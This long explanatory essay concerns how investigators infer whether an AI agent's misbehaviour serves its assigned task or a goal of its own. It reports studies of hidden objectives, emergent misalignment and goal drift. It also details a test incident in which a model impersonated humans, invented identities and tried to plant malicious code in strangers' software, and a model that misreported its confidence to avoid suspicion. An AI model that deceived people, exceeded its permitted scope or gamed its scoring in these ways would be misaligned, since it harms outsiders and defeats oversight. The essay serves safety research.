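Psychologists have argued for a century about how much a single act reveals about a person. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal, for example by changing their answers while marking their own tests. A child who cheated in one situation was only slightly more likely to cheat in another, and the average correlation between two honesty tests was about 0.23. Hartshorne and May concluded that honesty depends mostly on the situation.

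Walter Mischel extended the point to personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that correlations between a person's behavior in different situations, or between a personality questionnaire and behavior, rarely exceeded about 0.30. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9% of the variation in behavior.

Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are simply unreliable measurements, like single questions on an exam. When he averaged people's behavior and feelings over about two weeks, correlations that had been below 0.3 for single days often rose to 0.8 or more. A standard formula gives the correlation between two averages of k measurements each, when single measurements correlate at r:

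r_k = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.23 and nine honesty tests, this gives 2.07 / 2.84 = 0.73. So nine tests together can rank children by honesty fairly well, even though a single test hardly can.

But Epstein's result mostly concerned the same kinds of behavior on different days. In 1982, Mischel and Philip Peake found that different conscientious behaviors in college students, such as handing in work on time and keeping a tidy room, had an average correlation of only about 0.13, even after they averaged each behavior over many occasions. Repeated measurement can therefore give a reliable picture of one behavior without making it a good guide to others.

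Investigators of AI systems can collect far more observations, since they can put the same model in thousands of situations. But averaging those observations can establish only that a tendency exists, not why. A child with a high honesty score may value the truth or fear getting caught, and nine more tests of the same kind won't show which.

### Fifty-two oddities and one aim

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) provides the best constructed example of a single aim behind unrelated actions. The researchers trained a Claude model to do whatever reward models rate highly. Reward models are programs that score a model's responses during training, standing in for human raters. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to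 recipes that include chocolate, even when it makes no sense, and to answers that give a country's population in brackets. They give lower scores to health advice that tells people to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and to hide that it was doing this.

Each of these results was supposed to earn a high score. Without that connection, chocolate in a recipe and advice about chest pain would look like unrelated quirks.

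A collection of separate habits could produce the same behavior, so the researchers left some biases out of the later training. The model had read about these biases but never practiced exploiting them. It still exploited them, as one would expect if it had learned the aim and not just separate habits.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They held five biases out of training. When they trained the model to prefer high-scoring responses over low-scoring ones, it exploited the held-out biases more often. When they trained it only to imitate high-scoring responses, it learned the trained biases but exploited the held-out ones less than before, perhaps because the training examples were imperfectly filtered. Both versions add strange things to their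 answers, and someone who tested only the trained biases would have missed the difference between them.

The replication also found an internal feature that became active when the model recommended films, wrote needless decimal places or urged users to vote. The same feature responded to the invented documents. That suggests a common mechanism. But in the original Llama the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, so its activity is not clear evidence of an aim.

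Both studies included something close to a reversal test. The model read several news articles, one of which reported that reward models had a new preference, such as for bullet points. It then answered a question about a different article. For comparison, the researchers attributed the same preference to someone else, such as a mathematician. A model seeking high scores should follow the preference only when it belongs to reward models. Training increased the difference between the two cases by 11 percentage points in the original Claude model. In Llama, the increase was small and within the margin of error.

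That is decent evidence for the Claude model and weak evidence for Llama. A full reversal would target an oddity the model already has, such as adding chocolate to recipes. If an article reported that reward models had begun to penalize chocolate in recipes, a model pursuing high scores would leave it out, while one adding it out of habit would continue.

### How investigators found the aim

Marks and colleagues gave the model to four teams who didn't know what they were looking for. Three teams could examine its internals and training data, and all three found its aim. The fourth could only talk to the model and failed. All four teams could see the odd behaviors, but the link between those behaviors was much easier to find in the training documents.

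Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an AI agent working alone solved the same puzzle 13% of the time, because it tended to fixate on its first ideas. Pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The most useful tools were again those for examining the model's internals and searching its training data.

Even noticing the oddities is hard for an outsider. In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) had an ordinary Llama model review the replicated model's responses, and it flagged only 46% of those that exploited a bias. They also trained an add-on that switches on after the model has answered and reviews the answer using the model's own internal states. The add-on caught about 97% of the responses that exploited a bias, wrongly flagged about 5% of normal responses, and often named the specific bias. This helps with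 detection, but the model's training had included documents that explained its oddities in the same terms. A model whose aim arose by accident in training might be unable to give such an explanation.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of test to 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, from flattery to secret loyalty to a country. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access included the right behavior among its ten guesses in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which used a second model to generate varied texts for the target to complete, raised this to 58%. The gains came mostly on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. On models that had learned from example conversations, the gains were modest, and they largely disappeared after the more thorough of two kinds of training in concealment. Variety plausibly helps because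 a preference that covers many situations is hard to recognize from a few similar ones.

Quirks can also cause false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), harmless oddities helped mislead a team into flagging all three benign models it examined. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), an audit identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did.

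### Emergent misalignment

A model can also behave badly in many unrelated ways without any obvious goal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training a model to write insecure code without telling the user made it give dangerous advice and express hostility toward humans in conversations that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment.

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) produced emergent misalignment in three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by training them on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the trivia training and fell to 0.43 after retraining. With the code training,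 it rose to 0.39 and fell to 0.24 after retraining. These scores count only the worst of ten responses to each prompt, so they measure what a model can be led to produce more than how it usually behaves.

Stated intentions changed in a similar way. Across 15 versions of the models, the correlation between harmfulness and harmful intentions was 0.90. This is weaker evidence of a single preference behind both than it seems, because the versions include models that the researchers had deliberately pushed toward harm and back again. Any two things that changed with the training would correlate strongly.

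The retrained trivia models are more informative. Their score for harmful intentions fell from 0.92 to 0.09, almost back to normal, while their harmfulness stayed at 0.43. If one aim had been producing both, we would expect both to fall. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a newer benchmark, measures behaviors such as deception and sycophancy separately, which makes it easier to see when a model shows one without the other.

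It's hard to name an outcome that all this behavior would bring about. Some of the models described power-seeking aims when asked, but giving a wrong answer about the capital of Peru doesn't help anyone gain power. A more natural explanation is that the model has taken on the character of a villain, learned from many stories in which villains give bad advice and insult people.

A reversal test could check this. Suppose a user says he distrusts AI and always does the opposite of what it recommends, then asks whether to mix two cleaning products that are dangerous together. A model with the goal of harming him should now advise against mixing them, while a model playing a villain will probably still tell him to go ahead. Retraining the models on correct answers was not a reversal test, because it changed the models rather than the results of their actions.

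If the model did switch its advice, its malice would be a goal by the definition used here, since the model would be choosing whatever harms the user. Character and goals can overlap. A kind person who stops offering sweets to a child after learning the child is diabetic also has a goal.

### Whether models have coherent preferences

All of this assumes that a model has preferences stable enough to show up in different places. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argued that large models do. They asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving an animal, and tried to explain all the choices by giving each outcome a single value. In their statistical model, each outcome has an average value μ and some random variation σ, and the probability of choosing x over y is:

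P(x over y) = Φ( (μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²) )

Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 0.5, and it approaches 1 as x's average rises further above the other. Larger models' choices fit this description better than smaller models' did and contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o appeared to value human lives differently depending on the country.

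Other researchers doubt that answers to such questions measure anything stable. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested models' cultural values and found that the results varied widely with the format of the question. A model's agreement with a culture on some issues also did little to predict its agreement on others, which resembles Mischel and Peake's finding about students.

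A forced choice produces an answer even if the model has no preference. Suppose a model picks whichever option comes first 70% of the time. If the option to save an animal is always listed first, the model will seem to care about animals. Averaging over both orders, as Mazeika and colleagues did, brings the rate at which it picks the animal back to 50%. Testers can also ask which of the two outcomes the model would prevent. A model with a real preference should name the outcome it didn't choose before, while a model that just picks the option containing the word "animal" will give the same answer both times.

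The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model's choices can be consistent with each other within one format and still change when the format does. Consistency across formats matters more for investigating an incident, because the actions that need explaining are rarely answers to a questionnaire. Even stable answers would not show whether the model acts on them.

### Systematic and random errors

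If models mostly fail at random, a common preference behind their failures should be rare. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure this by giving models the same question at least 30 times and splitting their errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the error that comes from variance.

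The tests covered science and general knowledge questions, software problems, and questions about AI safety. Errors became more random as models reasoned longer or took more actions. This was also true between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. The effect of model size was mixed. Larger versions of the open-weight model Qwen3 made errors that were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were as random or more so, though this trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

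The conclusion drew strong criticism. RobertM's *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* objects that the measure has little to do with ordinary incoherence, since a model that almost never errs could still score as highly incoherent. A reader of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the 2023 post behind the study, had already pointed out that such a notion of coherence favors simple stimulus-response behavior, so a thermostat counts as very coherent. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the result about reasoning length may come from the questions, because a short argument may be able to justify only one or two of the options, while a long one can justify nearly any of them.

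In replies to RobertM's post, members of the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing word and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. They defended the main result, and one added that a deceptive schemer would count as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody wanted.

That defense works only for a schemer that acts nearly every time. Take a yes-or-no outcome, where 1 means that the agent deleted the monitor and 0 means that it didn't. If it deletes the monitor in a share p of runs, then:

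Bias² = p²

Variance = p × (1 − p)

Error-incoherence = p × (1 − p) / p = 1 − p

An agent that deletes the monitor in 90% of runs scores 0.1, while one that deletes it in 20% scores 0.8, whether it did so deliberately or by accident. A low rate of misbehavior therefore looks random on this measure almost by definition.

The score also depends on what the investigators record. If an agent disables the monitor in ten reruns by ten different methods, its commands look random but the outcome is always the same. On the classical account of goals, this plasticity is evidence for a goal. Conversely, a model that makes the same mistake every time may only have a quirk. The study is useful evidence that many failures on hard tasks don't repeat, and a failure that disappears on most reruns needs an explanation other than a stable preference. But its tasks gave models little opportunity to pursue anything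 except the right answer, so it can't establish how common hidden preferences are.

### Goals that change during a run

An agent's goal can also shift while it works. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had four models from 2024 manage a simulated investment fund. Some runs began with an instruction to maximize profit, and others with an instruction to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received emails and news articles that favored the opposite goal but didn't order them to change. The drift score is how much this pressure reduced the share of the budget invested in stocks that suited the original goal. If a model invested 80% of its budget in those stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

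Swapping the two goals partly tests whether the models had a background preference. The models drifted from both goals, by 0.51 to 0.93 from profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 from low emissions. If they had simply favored low emissions, they should have drifted only when told to pursue profit, so the pressure itself explains part of the drift. The greater drift from profit might reflect some underlying preference for low emissions, but the emails about emissions may also have been more persuasive, and the researchers found no objective way to compare the messages' strength.

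A firmer instruction to pursue only the assigned goal reduced the drift significantly. With it, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens. In other runs, models first pursued the opposite goal as a temporary step, and the longer they did so, the worse they were at switching back. In the published version of the study, Arike and colleagues add that the models' stated goals drifted along with their behavior. Newer models resist direct pressure much better, as in the hedge fund experiments described earlier.

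An investigator who pools actions from a whole run may therefore be combining actions that served two different goals. If the fund manager bought clean stocks for fifteen rounds and profitable ones for the next fifteen, the pooled purchases would appear to show no preference. Comparing actions from the same stretch of a run, or from separate runs with the same starting point, is safer.

### How many actions are enough

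An investigator needs fewer actions when each one is stronger evidence for a goal over the alternatives. Suppose an agent that wants to be unobserved chooses the less visible option 80% of the time, and an agent without that preference chooses it 50% of the time. Each less visible choice then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6 in favor of the preference, and each more visible choice has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4.

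Say the investigator starts with odds of 1 to 100 and wants to reach 10 to 1, which takes a combined ratio of 1,000. If every action goes the same way:

ln 1,000 / ln 1.6 = 14.7, so 15 actions

But an agent with the preference will make the other choice a fifth of the time, so the average contribution of an action is 0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 = 0.19, and the investigator needs about 36 actions.

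Those 36 actions have to be independent, in the sense that no other shared cause links them. If the agent is careless, its choices will go together even though it doesn't care who is watching. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. When n observations correlate with one another at ρ, they are worth about as much as this number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.2, 36 actions provide as much evidence as 4.5 independent ones, and collecting more can never raise that figure above 5, so ordinary observation might never provide enough evidence.

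Reversal tests need far fewer actions because carelessness rarely makes an agent switch to the opposite action. Suppose an agent with the preference switches in 80% of reversals and a careless agent does so in 10%. The agent with the preference is then eight times as likely to switch, and the same calculation gives about five reversals instead of 36 actions. All these percentages are invented, and a real investigation would have to estimate them by running models whose aims are known.

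Investigators can also mislead themselves by choosing the outcome after seeing the actions. The chance that ten unrelated coin-flip choices all favor one particular outcome is 1 in 1,024. But if an investigator tries 1,000 outcomes that are unrelated to one another, the chance that at least one fits all ten choices is about 62%. Investigators can guard against this by settling on an outcome and then predicting actions that nobody has looked at yet, as Marks and colleagues did with the biases they held back.

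## Whether the goal is the assigned task or the model's own

An AI agent that plans ahead, finds ways around obstacles and favors one outcome across unrelated actions is very probably pursuing a goal, but that goal may be its assigned task. An agent that pursues its assigned task recklessly shows planning and persistence as strongly as one pursuing a goal nobody gave it.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a test in which it was especially hard to tell whether the goal was the assigned task or the model's own.

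### Nineteen actions against real people and organizations

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, simulated networks that it used for capture-the-flag exercises. It gave the agents internet access so they could download tools, and it switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

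In the most serious run, Mythos 5 had to get into a small test network, but the instructions mistakenly prohibited the intended way of getting in. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that the model tried permitted methods and failed. It then noticed that a machine on the network contacted GitHub, a website where programmers share code. It decided to plant malicious code in a GitHub project belonging to people who had nothing to do with the test, expecting the machine to download it.

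Everything Mythos 5 did next was meant to get that code accepted. It opened an account, proposed the change, and wrote to the project's maintainers, who decide what goes into it, posing as a human programmer. An outside developer ran some of its code in isolation and warned the maintainers that it was malicious. Mythos 5 then invented another person to vouch for the change. When a reviewer pointed out problems, the model called them an "honest mistake" and pretended to fix them while trying to put the malicious code back, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). The project never accepted the code, and the run ended when the model used up its token budget. AISI found no resulting harm.

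The wording of the task explains part of this. AISI didn't tell the agents not to contact outsiders or deceive people, because it hadn't thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. In some runs, the prompt also prohibited using the network that the intended solution relied on, so an agent that obeyed had little or no chance of finishing. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with this flaw. But the flaw can't explain all the unsanctioned actions, since AISI also saw them in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

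AISI's first explanation was that the agent did all this to complete its assigned task, and that the deception was a by-product.

### Four ends that fit the same run

Completing the assigned task is one goal that would explain the run. Mythos 5 had to get the flag, no permitted method worked, and the maintainers were blocking a method that might. If that was its goal, the model should have stopped engaging with the project as soon as it had the flag or saw an easier way to get it.

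The model's goal may instead have been a high score. In an exercise like this, any correct flag normally counts as a success, however the agent got it. A score-seeking model does the task as long as that is the best way to score, so the two goals lead to different behavior only where the scoring is faulty. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes a case from an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to a small group of customers in April 2026. The model accidentally saw answers it wasn't supposed to use. It submitted the leaked value anyway, but widened the margin of error it reported so that the result would be "tight but not implausibly tight." Choosing a margin of error to avoid suspicion doesn't help a user who wanted an honest estimate, but it does help a model whose goal is to get credit for the answer.

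Strictly speaking, a model that pursues a high score is pursuing a goal of its own, but this case is worth treating separately because a company can often fix it by changing the scoring.

Another possibility is that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the puzzle it thought the testers had set, in which case it would have been carrying out a mistaken version of the assigned task. Designers of such exercises plant clues and fictional characters, and Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas." The seven runs in which it attacked the forbidden route also fit this explanation. It may have guessed, correctly, that the prohibition was an error and that the solution lay behind it.

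Finally, the model may have had a goal unrelated to the exercise, such as lasting access to machines outside the test. The flag would then have been an excuse, and getting malicious code into a public project would still have been the obvious first step.

### Why actions alone can't settle it

Simple arithmetic shows how easily several goals fit one action. Suppose that when the coding agent from the earlier example deletes the monitor, the tests speed up and nobody can observe the agent any longer. Let *s* be the value it puts on speed and *h* the value it puts on being unobserved. Deleting the monitor is worth s + h, and leaving it alone is worth 0, so the deletion makes sense for all of these agents:

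Wants only speed: s = 1, h = 0, total 1

Wants only to be unobserved: s = 0, h = 1, total 1

Wants speed and dislikes being unobserved: s = 5, h = −4, total 1

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proved a general version of this in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). They wanted to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. A reward function assigns a number to each situation the agent might be in. Even if the agent always acts optimally and the observer knows what it would do in every situation, many reward functions fit its behavior. One of them assigns zero to every situation, which makes any behavior optimal. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell had to add criteria, such as preferring functions that make the agent's actions much better than the alternatives.

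A new choice can narrow down what the coding agent wants. If the company offers it a faster computer but keeps the monitor running, that option is worth *s*. An agent that wants only to be unobserved will still delete the monitor, while an agent that dislikes being unobserved will take the computer. An agent that wants only speed has no reason to prefer either option, so it may still delete the monitor.

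Real agents also make mistakes, which adds a second unknown. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, write behavior as:

behavior = planner(reward)

The planner is whatever turns a reward function into actions, well or badly, so a weak planner with one goal can leave the same record as a strong planner with another. When Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted methods, it may have been trying to get the flag but lacked the skill. It may also have had the skill and failed on purpose to create a reason to go onto the internet.

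Armstrong and Mindermann proved that simplicity isn't enough to identify the right explanation of an agent's behavior. An observer can describe any agent as a perfect planner that wants to do exactly what it does, as a planner that does those things while wanting nothing, or as a planner that always picks the worst option and wants the reverse of what it gets. Each of these explanations needs only a description of the behavior plus a short fixed formula, so each is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation may well be longer, because it also has to specify which parts of the behavior reflect what the agent wants and which are errors.

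As with the robot described earlier, we can still prefer "heads for the door" to a long list of moves because it is simpler. But its simplicity doesn't show whether the robot wants to reach the door or just has a planner that always produces that movement.

To get further, an investigator has to make an assumption about the agent's abilities, which separate tests can support. If Mythos 5 regularly solved similar exercises within the rules, its failure here would look suspicious. But Anthropic judged that the faulty instructions made success within the rules "very difficult, if not impossible," so an honest failure is easy to believe.

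Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs can also make its goal hard to identify. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Alexis Bellot, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt (2025) assume that an agent acts on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on how precisely an observer can predict its choices in a new environment from its choices in familiar ones. Suppose one copy of Mythos 5 believes that all of GitHub is part of the exercise, while another believes that only this project is. Both attack the project, and another fifty runs of the same exercise might not distinguish them. A run in which the only useful project clearly belonged to strangers would distinguish them, because only the first copy would attack it.

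### A password that almost any goal would require

Some actions look like evidence of a particular goal because they are alarming. Anthropic examined eight other runs from the AISI test, and XenoSpectrum reports that in six of them Mythos 5 repeatedly guessed at the password of the computer it was working on. A reader might well take this for an attempt to escape.

But a model that wanted only the flag could use full control of its computer to install better tools. A model that wanted a high score could look for the flag in the test's own files, and one trying to guess what the testers had in mind could look there for clues. A model with plans of its own could use the password to remove restrictions or hide its tracks. If all four would guess at the password about equally often, the guessing has a likelihood ratio of about 1 between any two of them, so it doesn't help tell them apart. The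 philosopher Nick Bostrom calls it instrumental convergence when agents with very different final goals have reason to seek the same things along the way, such as access, money and information.

A model's actions after it gains access are more informative. A model that logs in to the computer, installs a scanner and returns to the test network has used the password for the exercise. If it also creates a hidden account that the exercise doesn't require and that will remain after the run, the aim of getting the flag no longer explains what it's doing. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox, the sealed environment that separated it from the institute's other systems. This is some evidence against escape as the aim, though the password guessing itself isn't evidence either way.

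### Sixteen edits and a prohibition

AISI researchers later tested whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the exercise (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*). They started from the test software's summary of the model's work, made just before the model submitted the malicious code. This summary used words like "persona" and "sim," so it passed the model's own false description back to the model. The researchers replaced these words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then either resumed its task for up to 50 turns, with another program simulating the outside world's responses, or answered questions about the maintainer.

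After about four edits, Mythos 5 acknowledged more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but its behavior didn't change. With all 16 edits, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs.

This is strong evidence against an honest mistake. If Mythos 5 had attacked the maintainer because it took him for a character in the puzzle, the edits that changed its answers should have changed its actions too. The model might still judge the situation differently while working than when someone asks. The runs with 16 edits give this some support, because the longer Mythos 5 had been working, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. But it had found no good evidence for that, so the belief, if it was one, seems to have come from working on the task.

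The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument from Mythos 5 that they considered clearly invalid, and all of them favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the maintainer's project as a sign that the testers had invented him. Many human programmers keep such files, so the file is weak evidence that he wasn't real. In 34% of its answers, the model argued that the exercise had to have a reliable solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the solution. Mythos 5 made more of these invalid arguments than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

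Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning. They think the motive was probably to complete assigned tasks, but say this is difficult to analyze. They suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training to confirm it.

An explicit prohibition had much more effect than the facts. When the researchers added a section headed DO NOT ATTACK to the summary, on top of the 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even the low end would worry a security team. But the 22 runs in which it stopped matter more for identifying the goal. A model working for a user would care what its notes permitted, while one that wanted access to outside machines for its own purposes would have little reason to,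 unless it expected someone to check. Mythos 5 may have continued in some of the three runs because the prohibition was in the summary rather than in the user's instructions, where a model would normally look for its limits.

### A hundred scenarios and eight models

The same team then tested whether the behavior was limited to one model and one incident. They wrote 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with a permitted target and a summary of earlier failed attempts, and ran eight models on them. They counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

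Neither Opus 5.5 nor GPT-5.5 attacked in any run, but their reasoning differed. Opus 5.5's reasoning mainly cited scope or harm. GPT-5.5's mainly cited practical obstacles, as did that of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 in the runs where they didn't attack. If a model gives up because it can't get an email account, that isn't evidence that it would respect the maintainer if it had one.

GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were made up. It is therefore much more plausible that GPT-6 Astra was trying to solve a puzzle in a fictional world than that Mythos 5 was, although GPT-6 Astra's attacks were still outside its instructions.

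The scenarios give little evidence about which of the four ends a model was pursuing. Each was a hacking challenge in which the permitted methods had already failed, so attacking an outsider would have served the task, the score, the supposed puzzle and many goals of the model's own. The scenarios do show that the AISI incident wasn't a one-off.

### How Anthropic's reading differs

Anthropic investigated the same run separately and described the behavior similarly, but with a different emphasis. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays that started early in the run. The rate fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark about possible harm to real people into what the model had already written. In replays that started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of cases, or 5% when an edit showed that it was dealing with real developers.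 Anthropic tentatively attributes this to a kind of momentum.

The drop from 83% to 13% is consistent with AISI's result, in which 16 edits made no difference. AISI made its edits when the model was about to submit the code, and Anthropic's late edits also did almost nothing. Both sets of results fit a model that can be deterred from an attack before it has settled on one, but hardly at all afterwards. Momentum and motivated reasoning are also compatible with each other, because a model that keeps going for whatever reason still has to write something about why. AISI's replays began from a summary, so any momentum didn't depend on the model seeing its own recent text word for word.

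The early edit also gives some evidence about the goal. A model trying to get into outside systems for its own ends shouldn't stop because of a remark about harm, but a reckless model that hadn't considered harm might. This evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, because Anthropic put the remark into the model's own reasoning, and the model may then have continued as a more careful character because of context momentum.

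Anthropic called the fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty" and had not seen such deception of real people in any earlier incident or internal test. It considered the overreach slightly less severe than in the package-upload incident, because here Mythos 5 tried permitted methods first. Neither judgment shows whether the dishonesty served the assigned task or a goal of the model's own. The model lied to people who were obstacles to getting the flag, whereas a model hiding its own goal would have had more reason to lie to its testers.

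The clearest disagreement is about newer models. In Anthropic's replays, models including Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 began the attack between 0% and 13% of the time, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI isn't willing to conclude that. In AISI's 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models raised it much more often. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behavior doesn't show what it would pursue otherwise, so AISI's caution seems right until someone can run the comparison with models that don't suspect they are being tested.

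### Observations that would favor an own goal

Planning, persistence and searching for access are consistent with all four goals, so an investigator has to look for behavior that the assigned task can't explain.

One such observation is that the agent keeps working after the task is done. If Mythos 5 had submitted the flag and then kept pressing the maintainers to accept its code, it could no longer have been doing so to get the flag. This test requires that the agent know it has finished, and some further work is innocent, such as checking a result or removing temporary files. The main AISI run provides no evidence on this point, because the model ran out of tokens without getting its code accepted.

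An agent may also accept a worse result on the task for the sake of something else. The coding agent would do this if it turned down a faster computer because its actions on that computer would be monitored. Investigators would need to rule out incompetence, and also ethical refusals, in which the model gives up the task because developers trained it to refuse.

In the AISI incident, an agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them. Such instructions help later agents more than the one that wrote them, so they could be a sign that it cared about something beyond its own flag. But the messages were about the challenge it was already working on, and a stuck agent has an ordinary reason to look for help. It would be more troubling if the agent had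 spent its remaining tokens helping others when it could have solved its own exercise.

The strongest evidence that a goal is the model's own would be that the model pursues it across different tasks. Suppose AISI put Mythos 5 on the same network and asked it to write documentation, then to translate a manual. Planting code in a stranger's project helps with neither task, so if the model still tried it, the hacking exercise could not be the explanation. A habit learned from many hacking exercises still might be, so the investigator would have to check whether the model adapted its methods to reach the same result. A model whose goal is high scores would also pursue one goal across all these tasks, but that goal would show in how it treated the scoring, not in an interest in strangers' code.

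### Anthropic's judgment on Mythos Preview

In April 2026, before any of these incidents came to light, Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had misbehaved to complete its assigned tasks or to pursue a goal of its own. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) concludes that the model probably has no dangerous coherent goals, but that it is willing to take misaligned actions "in service of completing difficult tasks." In the terms used here, Anthropic judged the model to be reckless rather than pursuing its own goal.

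The judgment rests partly on Anthropic's monitoring of training, which found the model expanding its access when something blocked it, but no clear case of deceptive or very surprising action that wasn't roughly aimed at the task at hand. Anthropic also searched its training tasks for any that would reward gaining power or influence in the wider world and found none that scored highly. The rest of the evidence comes from earlier models. Anthropic believes that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were not good enough at concealment to hide a coherent goal through months of heavy use, and nobody had seen the warning signs such a goal should have produced.

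The incidents of the following months are broadly what one would expect from a more capable successor if this judgment is right. Mythos 5 went to greater lengths than Anthropic had anticipated, but in pursuit of the assigned task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) still rates severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment as very unlikely, and lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

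All of this evidence depends on a hidden goal visibly affecting what the model does. A model that had concluded it couldn't risk getting caught would finish its tasks, stop when told to and never sacrifice a result, so its behavior would give no evidence of a goal of its own. Anthropic accepts that this is possible in principle but considers it very unlikely for models no more capable than Opus 4.6, because a model would probably have slipped up while developing such a strategy. Anthropic gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview, which was a bigger advance over Opus 4.6 than earlier releases had been over their predecessors.

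## Testing an explanation by changing the circumstances

When two goals would lead a model to the same actions, an investigator can rerun the model in circumstances where the goals would lead to different actions. Psychologists used this approach when they made rats averse to their food, and the UK AI Security Institute used it when it edited Mythos 5's notes about the maintainer. Model forensics makes this kind of test a routine procedure.

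*Model Incrimination* (Singh, Kroiz, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) describes that routine. Singh and Kroiz are the Aditya and Gerson who ran the funding-pitch experiment. An investigator starts by reading the model's chain of thought to collect possible reasons for the action. Each reason should imply something about how the model would act if one circumstance were different. The investigator changes that circumstance, reruns the model many times and compares how often it takes the action with and without the change. The researchers can't check an explanation against a known correct answer, so they look for several independent experiments that agree.

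Suppose the coding agent's reasoning mentioned both the monitor's heavy use of the processor and the security team that reads the monitor's log. If the agent deleted the monitor to save time, it should do so less often when the monitor uses almost no processing power. If it wanted to be unobserved, reducing the monitor's processor use should make little difference, but the deletions should become rarer when a second monitor, which the agent can't remove, records the same commands.

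Comparing rates takes more runs than one might expect. If a model misbehaves in 13% of runs, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in ten reruns is:

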